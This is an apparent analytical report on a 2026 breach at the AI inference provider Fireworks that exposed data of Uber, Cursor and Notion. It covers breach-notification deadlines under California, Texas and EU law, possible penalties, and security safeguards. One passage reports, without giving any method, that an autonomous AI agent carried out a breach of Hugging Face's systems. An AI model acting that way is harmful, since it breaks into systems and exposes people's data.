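News of a breach may have to pass through more than one other company before it reaches the people affected. If intruders copied Tidewater's 50,000 hotel exchanges from Fireworks, Fireworks would have to tell Tidewater, Tidewater would have to tell the hotels, and the hotels would have to tell their guests. Each company after Fireworks can act only once the one before it has passed on the news.

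In California, the supplier must notify the data's owner "immediately following discovery", according to a chart by the law firm Perkins Coie. Texas law is similar. Neither state sets a deadline in days, and Fireworks has not published the date it discovered that Notion's data was among the files, so it is hard to say whether Fireworks was late in warning Notion.

The supplier's duty to notify may not have applied to Uber's license files, because it covers personal information that the supplier maintains and Uber kept those files in its own storage. Fireworks had exposed a means of access to that storage, not the files themselves. Fireworks warned Uber anyway, and their contract may have required the warning.

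### The deadlines in California, Texas and the EU

Until 2026, California required companies to notify residents of a breach without unreasonable delay but set no fixed deadline. Senate Bill 446, enacted on 3 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025), requires companies to notify affected California residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, starting from 1 January 2026. If a company learns of the breach from a supplier, the 30 days start when the supplier notifies it, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025).

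The company may take longer if law enforcement needs the delay or if it has to determine the extent of the breach. A California Assembly analysis calls these exceptions "reasonable flexibility". If the company notifies more than 500 Californians, it must also send the state attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of telling them.

The Texas Legislature cut the time a company has to report a breach to the attorney general from 60 days to 30, for breaches that involve at least 250 Texans. The limit for notifying the people affected stayed at 60 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Data Breach Notification Law Update* (2023). Both periods start when the company determines that a breach occurred.

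Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is a company that decides how to use personal data, and a processor is a supplier that handles the data for it. Article 33 sets out what each must report and to whom, and Article 34 covers warnings to the people affected.

| | Supplier tells the data's owner | Owner tells the people affected | Owner tells the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
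| California | Immediately after discovery | Within 30 days of discovery or notification | Within 15 days of telling residents, if more than 500 |
| Texas | Immediately after discovery | Within 60 days of determining that a breach occurred | Within 30 days of determining it, if at least 250 Texans |
| GDPR | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely |

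#### Whether Uber met the deadlines

Uber's notice to Californians is dated 10 November. It met the 30-day deadline if the count starts on 13 October, when Uber found that the intruder had reached personal information, but was two days late if the count starts with Fireworks' warning on 9 October.

Uber probably has the stronger argument. Fireworks had told Uber that someone had used stolen credentials to get into its account, and Uber needed four more days to learn that the intruder had read personal information. The exception for determining the scope of a breach would cover an investigation of that length.

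In Texas the period plainly starts with Uber's own finding, so its report to the attorney general was due by 12 November. The state recorded the report on the 13th, but that may only be the day the office published it, since according to David's timeline, Uber filed with state attorneys general on the 10th.

#### Notion's customers in Europe

When an employee types something into Notion AI at work, the employer is usually the controller. Notion is then its processor, and Fireworks is a processor working for Notion. European regulators generally treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has told it. A German company that heard from Notion on 9 November therefore had until 12 November to report to its regulator, unless it could conclude that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

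Three days is a short time to read through months of conversations, but the GDPR lets a company report what it knows by then and send the rest later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

### Which stolen data trigger a duty

California's and Texas's breach notification laws list the types of personal information they cover. Both include a person's name combined with information a thief could use for fraud, such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number or a bank account number with its access code. California also includes an email address or username combined with the password to an online account. The GDPR instead covers any information about a person who could be identified, even indirectly.

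Suppose a thief had taken each of the following, and that both state law and the GDPR applied.

| Stolen item | California and Texas | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| License images with names and numbers | Covered | Covered |
| Tidewater's OpenAI key | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hotel guests' names and bookings | Covered only where an email includes a listed detail, such as a passport number | Covered |
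| A chat about the writer's knee surgery, without the writer's name | Probably not covered in California; possibly in Texas, which protects health information that identifies someone | Covered if someone could work out who wrote it |
| Partly trained model weights | Not covered | Covered only if someone could extract personal data from them |

An API key identifies a company's account and usually reveals nothing about a person, so losing one creates no duty under these laws until a thief uses it to reach personal data. By then, a warning is too late to prevent the theft. Uber had to notify its drivers because the key gave access to their licenses. If it had given access only to road maps, Uber would not have had to notify the public, and Fireworks' only duty to warn Uber would have come from their contract.

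A training dataset can also fall outside the state laws. Tidewater's 50,000 exchanges contain names, arrival dates and complaints, and most would not require notice under California law. A few guests will have sent a passport number or a card number with its security code. Tidewater would have to notify those guests, so it would need to search the whole dataset to find them.

California's law requires notice of a breach of encrypted information only if the thief also got the means to decrypt it (Justia, *2022 California Code*, 2022). This exception would be little help to a company in Uber's position, because cloud storage commonly encrypts files on its disks but decrypts them for anyone with a valid credential, which the intruder had.

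DWT's *California* lists the state as having no harm threshold, so a company must notify people whether or not it expects the breach to hurt them. Having found no misuse of the licenses therefore doesn't exempt Uber there.

### Early warnings and early mistakes

Fireworks found the first intrusion on 6 October and published its bulletin on the 9th, which is fast by the standards of breach law but was too late to stop the intruder from reading Uber's files on the 7th. According to David's timeline, Uber cut its connections with Fireworks the day it received the warning. If Fireworks had warned every customer on the 6th, Uber might have closed the storage in time. Fireworks may not have known that day whose credentials the intruder held, but it could have asked every customer with stored secrets to replace those secrets.

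Acting on a warning that broad takes time and can interrupt a customer's service. Tidewater's email program, for example, stops working if someone cancels its OpenAI key before installing the new one, and a larger company may have dozens of keys to replace. Suppose 1,000 of Fireworks' 10,000 customers had stored secrets, and each spent ten hours replacing them at $100 an hour. The total would be $1 million, about as much as thieves ran up at some of the organizations in Google's study of stolen AI access before anyone cut them off. Most thefts cost far less, but the warning would also have protected data such as Uber's licenses. On these numbers, Fireworks should have sent the warning.

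There are better reasons for waiting. An intruder who reads a public notice may hurry to copy more data or erase the traces, and police sometimes ask a victim to stay quiet while they investigate. A supplier can still warn its customers privately in both cases, though a message to thousands of companies won't stay private for long.

Early accounts also tend to be wrong about how far a breach went. The bulletin of 9 October reported no evidence of access to datasets, but according to the account of 17 November, the first intruder had reached some by 7 October. Fireworks may have honestly reported what its investigators had found in three days.

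The mistaken reassurance could still delay warnings from companies that relied on Fireworks. If Tidewater had stored a dataset there but no secrets, it would have read the first bulletin and reasonably done nothing until 9 November, 31 days later. Its legal deadlines would not have started either, because they depend on when Tidewater discovers the breach or hears of it.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, worded its notice more carefully after a break-in in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days of the discovery, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still assessing whether any customer data was affected. Northflank went further in October and told its customers to assume that all their environment variables had been exposed.

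Fireworks' first warning to Notion, which concerned only test data, was also incomplete, but it was useful because it led Notion to disconnect from Fireworks three days before learning that customer data might be involved. A supplier can safely tell customers what to replace or switch off before it understands the breach, but it should be slower to tell them what is safe.

### Penalties and possible claims

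After intruders stole drivers' license numbers from Uber in 2016, the company paid them $100,000 and told neither the drivers nor the authorities for about a year. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and Washington, D.C., over the delay. The notice in the Fireworks case came much sooner, 32 days after the first warning. But the settlement's ten-year rules on credentials should still be in force, so a state could ask whether the storage Uber built for Fireworks complied with them. The rule about leaving credentials readable in code on outside platforms does not clearly cover a key stored as a secret.

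Fines for late notice alone can be modest. Texas can fine a company up to $100 a day for each person it fails to notify on time, with a limit of $250,000 per breach. Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart Texas* shows that the state's notification duty extends to people who live in other states. The GDPR allows much larger fines for breaking its notification rules, up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

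A company can owe more for poor security than for late notice. Californians can sue a business that failed to take reasonable care of certain unencrypted data, including license numbers, and claim between $107 and $799 each without proving a financial loss. If 3,000 of Uber's victims lived in California, their claims would total between about $320,000 and $2.4 million. They would have to show that Uber's security was unreasonable. It would help them that Uber's monitoring raised no alert, but Uber could reply that the intruder used valid credentials stolen from another company. Uber's contracts with drivers have also long sent disputes to private arbitration, which makes a joint lawsuit harder.

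Fireworks' customers would have to rely mainly on their contracts. Notion's position looks the strongest, because Fireworks had promised it zero data retention. That would not help Notion if the data came from a service the promise didn't cover. Contracts of this kind often cap what a supplier must pay, sometimes at one year's fees, which could be far less than the breach cost the customer.

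## Which safeguards would have limited the damage

Several common safeguards might have kept some of the data from the intruders, though none would have prevented all three losses. Sending suppliers less data and deleting it sooner would have been the most broadly useful, because this reduces the loss however an intruder gets in. Contracts can settle who pays for a breach, though they can't recover the data.

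| Safeguard | Uber's license files | Cursor's traces and extension | Notion's transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Might have prevented the theft | Might have prevented the attack | No effect |
| Keys that work only from named networks | Might have prevented the theft | Might have prevented the attack | No effect |
| Removing secrets before sharing data | No effect | Would probably have protected the extension, but not the traces | Would have protected the keys, but not the conversations |
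| Sending less data and deleting it sooner | Fewer victims | Far fewer traces to steal | Perhaps nothing to steal |
| Alerts on unusual reading | Might have cut the theft short | Might have cut the attack short | Only Fireworks could have used them |
| Separating research machines from customer data | No effect | Useful only if the second intrusion exposed the key | Useful only if the second intrusion exposed the transcripts |

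### Keys that expire or work only from certain places

Short-lived credentials, such as the temporary passes that Fireworks recommended for Amazon buckets, often last about an hour. Fireworks also accepted static keys.

Replacing a static key on a schedule is a weaker version of the same idea. If Tidewater changes its key every 90 days, a key stolen on a random day will work for another 45 days on average.

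An hour is still long enough to do a lot of damage, since a fast connection could have copied all of Uber's license files in about 20 minutes. Short-lived credentials mainly help against a thief who has lost access to the system that issues new ones. The person who read Uber's files may have lost that access, because the theft came the day after Fireworks found the first intrusion and began to contain it. But Fireworks later dated the end of that intrusion to 7 October, the day of the theft, so the intruder may still have been inside and able to request new credentials.

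The main drawback of temporary credentials is the engineering time they require. Someone has to set up trust between the two companies' systems, and long jobs must renew their credentials without failing halfway. The service that issues the credentials also has to support temporary ones.

A customer that has to use a lasting key can list the network addresses it may be used from. The storage service then refuses requests from any other address, even if they include the right key. A thief gains little by faking an address, because the service would send the file to the faked address.

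After the attack, Cursor expanded network restrictions across its suppliers "where possible", so that stolen credentials would not work outside their intended location. This suggests that some of its credentials had worked from anywhere. If the Fireworks key was one of them and the attacker used it from an outside computer, a restriction would have stopped the attack at the first step. Restrictions might also have stopped the attacker from later using other stolen credentials to enter Cursor's business software and its extension cache.

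The list is hard to keep up to date as the provider adds machines, and a missing address would stop the customer's jobs. Tidewater could allow every address at Google Cloud, but then a thief could rent a machine there for a few cents and use the key from it. The restriction works best if the provider sends its traffic through a few fixed addresses and tells customers what they are. It does not stop an intruder working from the provider's own machines.

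Organizations can limit what a key opens as well as where it works. In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US standards agency NIST tells organizations to give each user or program only the access its task requires. Cursor followed part of this advice by making its key read-only. Fireworks did not follow the advice for evaluation jobs and gave each evaluator all of the customer's secrets. If Tidewater's evaluator had received only the OpenAI key, an intruder in that job would not have found the key to the storage bucket.

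A spending limit works similarly. If OpenAI refused further requests once Tidewater's key had run up $200 in a day, a thief could cost Tidewater at most $200 a day instead of $100,000. The limit would also stop Tidewater's own program on an unusually busy day, so Tidewater would need a separate key for evaluation.

### Removing secrets from data before sharing it

Cursor's attacker got beyond the storage bucket using passwords that Cursor had left in the agent traces. If Cursor had removed every working password, the attack would probably have ended with the theft of the traces.

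Removing every credential from shared traces is difficult, and an attacker may need only one. If a company shares 100,000 traces, 1,000 of them contain a working credential, and its redaction software finds 95% of those credentials, 50 will remain.

A company can detect its own secrets more reliably, because it knows what they are. Cursor could have searched the traces for every password and key in use at the company, which would have caught even a database password that follows no pattern. It couldn't have done this for its users' passwords, because it has no list of them.

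For those, the company could have an AI model read each trace and mark anything that looks like a credential. If the 100,000 traces averaged 50,000 tokens, the model would have to read 5 billion tokens, which would cost about $350 at Fireworks' average price of roughly 7 cents per million. The company would need to run the model on its own machines, though, to avoid sending the unredacted traces to a supplier.

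Redaction software can also have faults. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes one in the software kits for LangSmith, a service that records what AI programs do. The kits had a setting to hide a model's answers, but when an answer arrived piece by piece, as it does in most chat programs, older versions still recorded every piece in full. Programmers who had turned on the setting would have had little reason to check whether it worked.

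At Notion, redaction would have kept API keys out of the transcripts but left the conversations readable. It would not have helped Uber, because Uber probably wanted a model to read the names and addresses on the licenses.

### Sending less data and deleting it sooner

The GDPR makes this safeguard a legal duty for personal data. Article 5 limits companies to the data they need for a purpose and bars them from keeping it in identifiable form longer than they need it. NIST's catalog also includes a control for minimizing personal information in testing, training and research.

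Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* advises companies to check whether a supplier needs original ID images or only the text extracted from them. If a model had already read the licenses and Uber only needed the results, Uber could have deleted the images. If Fireworks was training a model to read licenses, it needed images, but perhaps not from 149,346 people. Limiting the sample to 400 people from each state and Washington, D.C., would have cut the total by 86%, to 20,400. Only Uber could have tested whether a model trained on so few would read licenses well enough. Uber could also have added invented licenses, which would expose nobody, but a model trained on clean invented images may do worse on a blurred photograph of a real license.

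Cursor's traces were mostly from 2025. A rule that deleted traces after 90 days would have removed nearly all of those by October 2026, along with any passwords in them. But Cursor kept these traces for what it calls historical offline analysis, and a company that deletes its training data may later be unable to work out why a model behaves badly.

Notion had the least to lose by deleting early. It needed only a category for each conversation, so Fireworks didn't need to keep its copy once the model had answered. But a customer can't easily check whether a supplier has deleted something, and Fireworks still had a copy of the transcripts after Notion had deleted its data there. A customer gets more certainty by not sending the data. For example, Notion could have run a small classification model on machines it controlled, though it would have had to maintain them.

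### Alerts on unusual reading by valid accounts

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes software that learns each user's normal behavior and alerts the company when a user downloads far more than expected. These alerts work poorly for training jobs, which read whole datasets anyway, unless the software also has a list of scheduled jobs.

Even with such a list, the software would still raise some false alarms. If Uber ran 20 jobs a week and the software wrongly flagged one in 50, staff would investigate a false alarm about once every two and a half weeks, which is manageable.

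With even less effort, Uber could have set up a decoy by putting a fake license in a folder that no job used and setting an alert for anyone who opened it. The alert would have gone off if a thief copied everything, but not if the thief copied only the files named in past jobs.

An alert also has to lead to action quickly. If the theft took 20 minutes, a security engineer who responded after half an hour would be too late. Uber could have set the storage to cut off access automatically, but a false alarm would then interrupt a real job. Attackers may also work faster than they used to, since Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent carried out the July 2026 breach of its systems.

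According to Cursor, its monitoring detected the attacker only after they had used passwords from the traces to enter the company's business software. An alert on the first unusual read of the storage bucket would have given Cursor a better chance of replacing those passwords in time.

Notion could not have watched for the theft of its transcripts, because the copies were on Fireworks' systems. The first intruder went unnoticed there for two months, which suggests that Fireworks' monitoring, like Uber's, had trouble recognizing a thief with valid credentials.

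### Separating research machines from customer data

A provider can keep its researchers' machines on a separate network, under separate accounts, with no credentials that give access to customers' data. NIST tells organizations to control the use of live data in systems under development and to protect those systems as strictly as the data in them requires.

Separating the research machines from customer data would not have helped Uber, whose files the intruder read on 7 October, more than two weeks before the second intrusion. It might have protected Cursor's key and Notion's transcripts, if the second intrusion exposed them. Because that intrusion also reached some production systems, Fireworks would have needed to block the route from the research machines to those systems as well as remove customer data from the research machines.

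Separating engineers from real customer data slows an inference provider's work. If one of Tidewater's training jobs keeps failing because of an odd character in a guest's email, a Fireworks engineer can find the fault fastest by reading the email. The fault might never appear in tests with invented data. Fireworks could let engineers open real data on a locked-down machine for a few hours and record what they read, but it would have to pay for extra machines, and engineers would spend time waiting.

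Customers can't install this safeguard. They can ask the provider how research machines get their data, but the answer is hard to check from outside.

### What zero data retention would have protected

Zero data retention covered Fireworks' inference service, but not the secrets, billing records, datasets and partly trained weights that DoNews lists among the exposed data.

The files taken from Uber and Cursor were in those companies' own storage, so even perfect retention rules at Fireworks would not have protected them. Of the three customers, the retention promise could have protected only Notion, whose data was still at Fireworks.

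Customers should still prefer a provider that offers zero data retention, because a breach can't expose prompts the provider never stored. But they should ask which services the promise covers, and separately list everything else they give the provider.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

Companies also rely on SOC 2 reports when they choose suppliers. An independent accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. If a control required departing employees' passwords to be cancelled within a day, for example,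 the auditor would compare departure dates with cancellation dates.

This is useful evidence that a company has basic security procedures and follows them. It doesn't show that nobody can break in, and it leaves several other gaps.

A report on the year to 30 June 2026 would not cover the breaches, because the first intruder did not enter Fireworks until 3 August.

Auditors also usually check only a sample. Suppose a company should have canceled 300 credentials during the year and missed one, which may be all a thief needs. An auditor who checks 25 of the 300 has about an 8% chance of finding it.

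In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes the system that the auditor will examine, so the report may leave out research machines. It may also leave out a cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. With such gaps, a customer that read only Fireworks' report might have learned little about the route of the second intrusion. Whether Fireworks' report had them isn't public, because companies normally show these reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

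A SOC 2 report often lists precautions that customers must take themselves, such as protecting their own keys. Customers who look only for the SOC 2 logo on a supplier's website will miss them.

Notion has a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers Notion AI, and says it requires equivalent standards from its suppliers. Fireworks still kept data that Notion expected it to discard. Fast Track (2025), a software company, announced a cyberattack on two of its clients and reassured readers in the same notice that it was "SOC 2 certified". These cases show that a supplier can pass an audit and still lose its customers' data. Audits may still be useful, since companies without them may suffer more breaches.

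### The earlier breaches at Braintrust and Mixpanel

The breach at the evaluation platform Braintrust closely resembled Fireworks' first intrusion. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, intruders got into one of the company's Amazon accounts and probably obtained the keys customers stored there to use AI models. Braintrust discovered this on 4 May 2026 and emailed customers the next day. It confirmed that the breach had affected one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their AI use.

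Braintrust warned every administrator whose organization had stored such keys, whether or not it knew the breach had affected them, and advised all customers to replace their keys. The keys at risk belonged to whole organizations, so separate keys for each project, with spending limits, would have reduced what a thief could do with one. Alerts would also have worked better than they did at Uber, because testing uses a fairly predictable amount of AI, and a thief reselling as much access as possible would stand out.

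OpenAI used Mixpanel, a company that analyzes how people use websites, on the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) explains that an intruder at Mixpanel copied a dataset that may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. The breach involved no keys. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

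The intruder had not obtained any passwords or keys, so OpenAI did not advise anyone to replace them. It could only tell users to watch for fraudulent emails. Sending Mixpanel less data would have protected those users, whereas expiring keys, network restrictions and redaction of passwords would not have done so once Mixpanel held their details. Mixpanel could probably have counted visits and clicks using a random number for each user instead of a name or email address, though OpenAI would then have had to match the numbers to its customers itself.

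Sending less data is the only safeguard that would have helped in all three breaches. Restrictions on keys would have helped at Braintrust and Fireworks. Separating research machines would have helped only at Fireworks, judging by what the companies have published.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, just as Cursor and Notion later stopped using Fireworks. Leaving a supplier prevents further losses there, but the new supplier may hold the same data. OpenAI also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

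A more recent breach shows how much work stored keys can create. Acquia, which hosts websites, warned in November 2026 that intruders might have copied customers' environment variables. Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026) tells all customers to replace every credential stored in its systems and to delete the old ones permanently, not just disable them. Customers also have to check their logs at every service that issued a credential. Acquia gave them an exact time to search from, 9:59 a.m. UTC on 19 November, whereas Fireworks' customers did not learn until 17 November that the first intrusion had begun on 3 August.

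### Who was responsible

Fireworks lost the credentials, and its customers could not have prevented this because they couldn't repair the flaw in its service, monitor its internal systems or control what its research machines could access. Fireworks also chose to give each evaluator every secret. A company with more than 10,000 customers can fix such a problem once for all of them, which takes much less work than having each customer work around it.

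The customers chose what to share and how widely each key worked. Only Uber could have put fewer licenses in the storage, which its own security team oversaw, and only Cursor could have removed the passwords from its traces before Fireworks had access to them. A customer can also limit the addresses from which its key works, but it needs the provider's help to know which addresses to allow.

Uber had more reason than most companies to be careful. Its 2018 settlement over the earlier theft of license numbers required it to protect users' data and hire an outside party to assess its data security, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. However, Uber had kept the Fireworks storage separate from its other systems, so the stolen credentials gave access to nothing else, and it cut the connection the day it received the warning.

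Fireworks bears most of the responsibility for the thefts from Uber's storage and Cursor's bucket, since both began with access that it failed to protect. Cursor bears more of the responsibility for the malicious extension, because the attacker reached its users' computers with passwords that Cursor had left unredacted in old training data. For Notion, responsibility depends on why Fireworks still had the transcripts. If an ordinary inference service had kept them, Fireworks broke its promise. If Notion had used a service that needed stored files, it should have known that the promise didn't apply and deleted the files after each job.
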